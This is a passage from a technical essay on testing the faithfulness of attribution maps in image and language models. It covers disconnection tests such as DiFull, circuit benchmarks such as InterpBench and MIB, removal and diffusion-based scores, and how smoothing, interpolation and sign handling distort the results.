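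Wei and colleagues delete units of reasoning from the text and measure the change in the average log probability of each later unit. In a variant that needs less computation, they set the attention weights of a unit to zero in only one block of the network. Information from the unit can still pass through the other blocks, so this variant doesn't disconnect the unit, though it might predict the effect of deleting it.

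None of these experiments is a disconnection test, because none has a region that is known to have had no effect on the output. The size of the change also has problems as a measure of faithfulness. But when Lan and colleagues or Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide a token from all the others in every layer, they make almost exactly the cut that a disconnection test requires. They make it after computing the map on the complete network, whereas a tester would make it first, then compute a new map on the masked network and check whether the hidden token gets any credit.

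AT2 would pass, because every attention weight on the hidden token would be zero. MACS would give the token a tiny positive raw score. In each layer, it takes the largest attention weight on a token, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2, and it then multiplies the results from all layers. A token that receives no attention still gets 0.2 per layer, so its raw score over the 32 layers of the model in the experiments is about 4 × 10⁻²³. Like RISE's offset, this score breaks the dummy axiom, but it is far too small to matter on a heat map. MACS then subtracts the average score over all tokens, so the hidden token would usually end up with a negative score, which a reader could misinterpret as evidence against the output.

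### Where the tests are missing

DiFull seems to have no published counterpart for transformers. Nishankar and colleagues measure faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computing time, but none of these measures uses a disconnected region. When comparing earlier benchmarks, they list the one by Rao and colleagues as covering only convolutional networks.

This gap is surprising, because the mask would take little work and people regularly apply Grad-CAM, the method that most needs checking, to transformers. Transformer researchers may prefer removal experiments, which give some information about every token and need no special input.

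### Training components to have no effect

The closest existing work concerns circuits, the sets of internal components and connections that a language model uses to perform a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, so that researchers can check whether a method for finding circuits identifies the right components.

Most of the models start from a short program that a tool called Tracr turns into the weights of a transformer. These weights are mostly zero and look nothing like those of a trained network, so Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to do the same task with the same circuit. They also give it extra attention heads that should have no effect. During training, they run the network on an input $b$, replace the activation of such a component $V$ with the one it has on another input $s$, and penalise the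 network if its answer is no longer the correct one, $y_b$:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s\big).$$

Training continued until these replacements left every answer on the validation data unchanged. With otherwise identical training but without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and measures the effect, clearly did better than a method that learns which components to keep. A fast method based on plain gradients did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The benchmark may partly explain the poor result for plain gradients, because the gradients in these models were very small, possibly due to the special training.

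The extra components are inert in a weaker sense than a disconnected region. Training covers only inputs from the task, so a component may still affect the output on other inputs. Its effect may also be constant. If a head adds 3 to a logit on every input, replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers the logit by 3. Gupta and colleagues found that setting components outside the circuit to zero affected the output, while replacing them with their average activation did not. They suggest that their circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as unreliable. They also count only changes in the answer, or changes of at least 0.05 on numerical tasks, whereas changing a disconnected region cannot alter the output at all.

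InterpBench therefore gives better evidence about circuits than a removal score, though it can't prove that credit for an extra component is wrong. It also doesn't test attribution to the input, because its inert parts are heads and layers rather than words.

For larger models, researchers have no complete list of which components affect the output. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for finding circuits in language models, and it defines a circuit as a set of components and connections. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report that their method leads MIB's public ranking with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The score measures how well a model keeps its preference for the right answer when researchers swap the activations of all but the highest-ranked components. It can exceed 1 because swapping the activations of components that oppose the right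 answer can make the preference stronger than in the unmodified model. A high score shows that the ranking finds components that matter, but not how much credit it gives to components that have no effect.

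## What does passing the test prove, and how can the score mislead?

Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check. A good attribution method has to pass it, but a bad one can pass too, because the score doesn't depend on how a map divides credit within the connected cell. Suppose that cell has four parts and the logit depends only on the first. The map (1, 0, 0, 0), the uniform map (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the random map (0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.2) all score 1 if the other cells get nothing, but only the first is right.

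Reversing every sign in a map usually doesn't change the score either. If a faithful map gives two parts of the connected cell 4 and −1, the reversed map gives them −4 and 1. The reversed map gives positive credit only to the part that lowered the logit, but that part is in the connected cell, so the score is still 1.

### Why gradient methods pass almost automatically

Gradient methods assign zero attribution to a disconnected pixel because no path leads from it to the logit. This is true for any image, even in a network with random weights.

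A useless method can pass the test. Suppose a method assigns each pixel a random positive number, then changes that number to zero wherever the gradient is zero. Its map would look like static, but it would score 1 on every DiFull grid.

The test therefore can't rank gradient methods against each other. Rao and colleagues sorted each method's maps from best to worst before averaging them. On DiFull, the gradient methods' maps all had the same score, so the researchers sorted these maps by the total credit in the target cell instead.

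Gradient methods are still useful in the test as a control. If Input×Gradient at the input layer credits a disconnected cell, either the cut is incomplete or the code has a fault. Zero credit doesn't prove that the cut is complete, because a connected pixel can also have a zero gradient, so the tester still needs to check the cut by varying the region's content. A pass means more for a method whose formula doesn't guarantee one, such as a second network trained to predict attribution maps.

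### What the localisation score leaves out

The localisation score counts only positive attribution. A map that gives 6 to the connected cell and −6 to a disconnected one therefore scores 1, even though half of its attribution by absolute value falls on a cell that could not have affected the output. Someone reading the map would wrongly conclude that the picture in the disconnected cell counted against the class. With absolute values, which Zhou and colleagues used for planted watermarks, the score would be 0.5.

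The tester can also lose the signs of attributions before computing the score. A colour pixel has three attributions, one per colour channel, and Rao and colleagues add them together. For Gradient and guided backpropagation, they also take absolute values. If a disconnected pixel has channel scores of 3, −3 and 0, adding them gives 0, so the pixel appears to have no credit. Taking absolute values first gives 6. Two testers with the same map could therefore disagree about whether it contains an error.

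When a map has no positive attribution, the formula divides zero by zero. Rao and colleagues give such maps a score of 0, which can penalise a faithful map. If the connected picture contains only evidence against the chosen class, the correct attributions are all negative, and the map gets the same 0 as one that places all its positive attribution on the disconnected pictures. This should be rare in their grids, because the network was at least 99% confident about each picture. Wróbel and colleagues leave such maps out, which avoids penalising faithful ones but can hide how often a method produces no positive attribution. Under either rule, readers need to know how many maps it affected.

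The score is also a ratio, so multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change it. A map with 6 units inside the target cell and 4 outside scores 0.6, and so does one with 0.006 inside and 0.004 outside. If the units are those of the logit, the first map misplaces a substantial amount of attribution and the second almost none. The two maps would also look identical after rescaling for display.

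The score also depends on the relative areas of the connected and disconnected regions. In a 2 × 2 grid, the three disconnected cells together have three times as many pixels as the connected one. If every connected pixel gets 1 and every disconnected pixel gets 0.1, the score is 1/(1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 0.77. On a heat map, this misplaced credit would look like a faint haze. The same amount concentrated in a few pixels would give the same score but show up as bright spots on the wrong pictures, which would be much more likely to mislead someone.

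### Credit that spills over the border

A method can assign no attribution to a disconnected cell and still score below 1 if the experimenters resize its attribution map afterwards. Rao and colleagues enlarge coarse maps with bilinear interpolation, which averages values from both cells near the border and so spreads some attribution into the disconnected cell.

How much enlarging a map lowers its score depends on the size of the original grid and on where the credit lies. Suppose a map of VGG19's last convolutional layer spreads its credit evenly over the 14 × 14 positions of the top-left picture. Enlarging it to 448 × 448 pixels lowers its score from 1 to about 0.98. In ResNet-152, where each picture has only 7 × 7 positions in the last layer, the score falls to about 0.96. If a single VGG19 position beside one border has all the credit, an eighth of it spreads into the neighbouring picture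 and the score is 0.875. If that position is in the corner where all four pictures meet, the score is only 0.77. These figures come from the interpolation formula, not from experiments.

People also smooth attribution maps deliberately, because pixel maps from gradient methods are noisy. Take a row of four connected pixels, each with a score of 1, beside a disconnected cell where every score is 0. Replace each score with the average of three pixels (the pixel itself and its two neighbours), and repeat the outermost value where the row ends. The four connected pixels now have 1, 1, 1 and ⅔, and the first disconnected pixel has ⅓. The localisation score is

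$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac23}{1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13} = \frac{3\tfrac23}{4} \approx 0.917.$$

The drop in score here comes entirely from the averaging, not from an error in the attribution method. If the connected row were 224 pixels long, the same filter would lower the score by only about 0.0015. The size of the drop depends on how wide the filter is relative to the cell.

Rao and colleagues applied much wider filters to Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. They used Gaussian filters, which take a weighted average in which nearer pixels count more, up to 257 pixels wide, although each picture in the grid is only 224 pixels wide. On VGG19, both methods' GridPG scores rose as the filter widened. With the widest filter, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though attribution at the input covers the whole network. SmoothGrad, which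 averages over noisy copies of the input, generally helped less and needed several passes through the network.

The DiFull scores fell slightly because the filter moved some credit across the cell borders. If a map's credit were spread evenly over the connected cell, its score would fall from 1 to about 0.9 with a 129-pixel filter and to about 0.8 with a 257-pixel filter. Real maps probably lose less, because objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph.

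Smoothing raises GridPG scores partly because GridPG ignores negative values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the target cell have attributions of 5 and −3, and two in another cell have 5 and −5. The score counts only the positive values, so it is 5/10 = 0.5. If we average each pair first, the target cell has 1 and the other cell has 0, so the score is 1. The other cell contributes nothing overall, which only the averaged map shows. Rao and colleagues give a similar explanation. In networks like these, the Input×Gradient scores of all pixels add up to the logit, apart from the effect of the network's constants, so a local average summarises what a small area contributed.

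On ResNet-18, smoothing also improved Integrated Gradients, but it didn't improve Input×Gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which ResNets have and VGG19 normally doesn't. Batch normalisation shifts the values entering the next layer so that they centre on zero, which makes their signs largely arbitrary, and Input×Gradient depends on those signs. When they repeated the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, smoothing again didn't systematically improve Input×Gradient. Since the two versions of VGG19 differ in little else, this is good evidence that batch normalisation is responsible, though it doesn't confirm the explanation about signs.

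A tester who compares smoothed and unsmoothed maps on DiFull alone would prefer the noisier, unsmoothed ones. The tester can avoid this by scoring the original map, before any enlargement or smoothing, or by leaving out a strip of the disconnected cells along the border, as wide as the spill. An 8-pixel strip is enough for bilinear enlargement of VGG19's last layer. The widest Gaussian filter would need a 128-pixel strip, which would cover more than half of each neighbouring picture, so scoring the original map makes more sense there. A strip can also hide errors near the border, so the tester should report the score with and without it.

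The spill is still misleading to anyone who looks at the finished map, because it colours pixels that could not have affected the output.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Since many methods pass a disconnection test, developers need other evidence to choose between them. The most common comes from removing pixels in the order that the map ranks them. Write $x_{-k}$ for the image without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels. The deletion score, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, define it, is the average output after each removal:

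$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f_c(x_{-k}).$$

A lower deletion score is better, because removing the most important pixels first should make the output fall quickly. If removing three pixels in the order one map ranks them gives logits of 4, 2 and 0, the map's score is their average, 2. Another map whose ranking gives 9, 6 and 0 has a score of 5, so it ranked the important pixels later. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

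These scores can distinguish maps that divide credit differently within the connected region, which a disconnection test can't do. But they depend only on the order of the pixels, so they don't detect errors such as RISE's offset. A method can therefore score well on deletion and badly on DiFull without either result being wrong.

Their main weakness is that they produce unnatural images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white ones. Painting over a black cat's most important pixels in black may strengthen the evidence for a black cat. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels to limit such effects.

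Even removal tests don't agree with one another. Gevaert and colleagues compared a range of quality measures on eight datasets and concluded that the measures seem to capture different properties of a map. Results on one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another, so they recommend evaluating methods separately for each use. Removal tests therefore provide no single ranking to compare with DiFull's.

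### Filling the gaps with plausible content

Zhu and colleagues try to solve the problem of unnatural images with a test they call FUD. It keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and replaces the others with noise. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then turns the result into a plausible picture. After every step, the program restores the kept pixels to their original values. Once the image is close to natural, the remaining changes follow the direction

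$$\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x).$$

The first term makes the image more plausible. The second lowers the classifier's confidence in the original class $y$, so that the model doesn't paint a new cat into the gap. The program then records the classifier's confidence in $y$, which should stay high if the map highlights the important pixels.

Zhu and colleagues measured how natural the altered images were with a detector of unusual inputs. Its score is 0.5 if it can't tell the altered images from ordinary photographs and 1 if it always can. With ResNet-50, it scored 0.90 on images from insertion and deletion, 0.71 on images from the filling method of Rong and colleagues, and 0.69 on images from FUD. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) offers another test meant to avoid unusual inputs, and its images scored 0.80. These scores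 don't show which attribution methods each test favours.

Confidence also fell more steadily under FUD. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the steadiness score rose from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 means that confidence falls at every step.

Neither result proves that FUD ranks methods correctly, because natural images and smooth curves don't provide a known right answer. The formula's second term is another reason for doubt. It uses the gradient of the classifier under test, so it could lower confidence through small changes that fool the classifier, even when the kept pixels contain good evidence. Zhu and colleagues recognise this risk for cases where only unimportant pixels remain, and they don't use FUD to evaluate those cases.

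The rankings changed a lot between tests. Of eleven methods, ISA, which searches for important pixels step by step, came first on insertion but tenth under FUD. BIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, came first under FUD but ninth on deletion. Only two of the eleven, Integrated Gradients and plain Gradient, also appear by name in the DiFull experiments. Both were near-perfect there, and they came third and fifth under FUD. So FUD separates methods that DiFull scores about the same, and the two tests don't conflict. But Zhu and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM, relevance propagation or RISE, so we can't tell whether methods that fail DiFull also do badly under FUD.

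### Removing parts of artificial birds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid unnatural images by generating the data themselves. Their 50 classes are artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can draw the same bird without its beak, and such a picture isn't unusual for the network because the training images include birds with missing parts.

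Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, take the change in the logit as that part's true importance, and check whether the attribution map ranks the parts in the same order. This tests how a map divides attribution among connected parts, which DiFull does not test. They acknowledge that the method assumes each part contributes separately. If a network recognises a species from either the beak or the tail, removing just one may leave the logit unchanged, so both would appear unimportant.

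Every method they examined was weak at ranking the parts by importance, including Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which are near-perfect on DiFull. A method can avoid highlighting disconnected pictures and still misjudge whether the beak or the tail mattered more.

In the overall scores, which combine several tests, Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss important parts and also do badly on DiFull, but probably for different reasons. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these methods' maps are too coarse for such small parts, whereas on DiFull Grad-CAM fails because it uses one weight per feature map. Input×Gradient does better than RISE on DiFull, but on the birds, which of the two did better depended on the network.

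One of their measures resembles a disconnection test. It counts a part or background object as unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%, and penalises maps that highlight it. But such an object is still connected and may have a small effect. Taken literally, the rule also covers an object whose removal raises the logit. That object clearly had an influence, so a map that gives it negative credit could be correct.

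Hesse and colleagues also warn that image grids may be unlike the images a network was trained on. This is a fair criticism of GridPG, where the network processes the whole grid at once, but not of DiFull, where it receives each picture separately.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Removal tests for language models can have a scoring fault similar to those of the localisation score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined two measures that treat each word's attribution, scaled between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping it. The sufficiency measure keeps the important words and rewards a small change in the model's prediction. The comprehensiveness measure removes those words and rewards a large change.

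A method that gives words higher scores overall keeps more of them, which makes a high sufficiency score easier to get. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while a method called Value Zeroing kept eight. With the language model Llama, random scores came second for sufficiency, ahead of every established method in the comparison.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, $\pi$:

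$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. If two words have scores of 0.64 and 0.16, the average is 0.4. To keep 60% of the words, the tester sets $\alpha$ to ½, which changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.4.

With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in both language models. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores beat three of the eight methods in one model and two in the other. Those two were plain Gradient and Input×Gradient, which would pass a disconnection test because they give zero to any word that comes after the prediction. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context to do the task. The test also removes words by setting their internal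 representations to zero, which is itself unnatural.

### What to disclose

Because a low score can come from the method, the enlargement or a faulty cut, readers need enough detail to tell these apart. A published disconnection test should state:

- which layer the method scored, and whether the result applies to pixels or to positions in that layer;
- how the experimenters enlarged or smoothed the maps, with the score before and after;
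- how wide a strip they left out along the border, if any, and what the score is without that exclusion;
- how they combined colour channels and treated negative values, how much negative credit fell on the disconnected region, and how many maps had no positive credit;
- which contents they tried in the region before the test, how far the logit moved, and how much it varied between identical runs.
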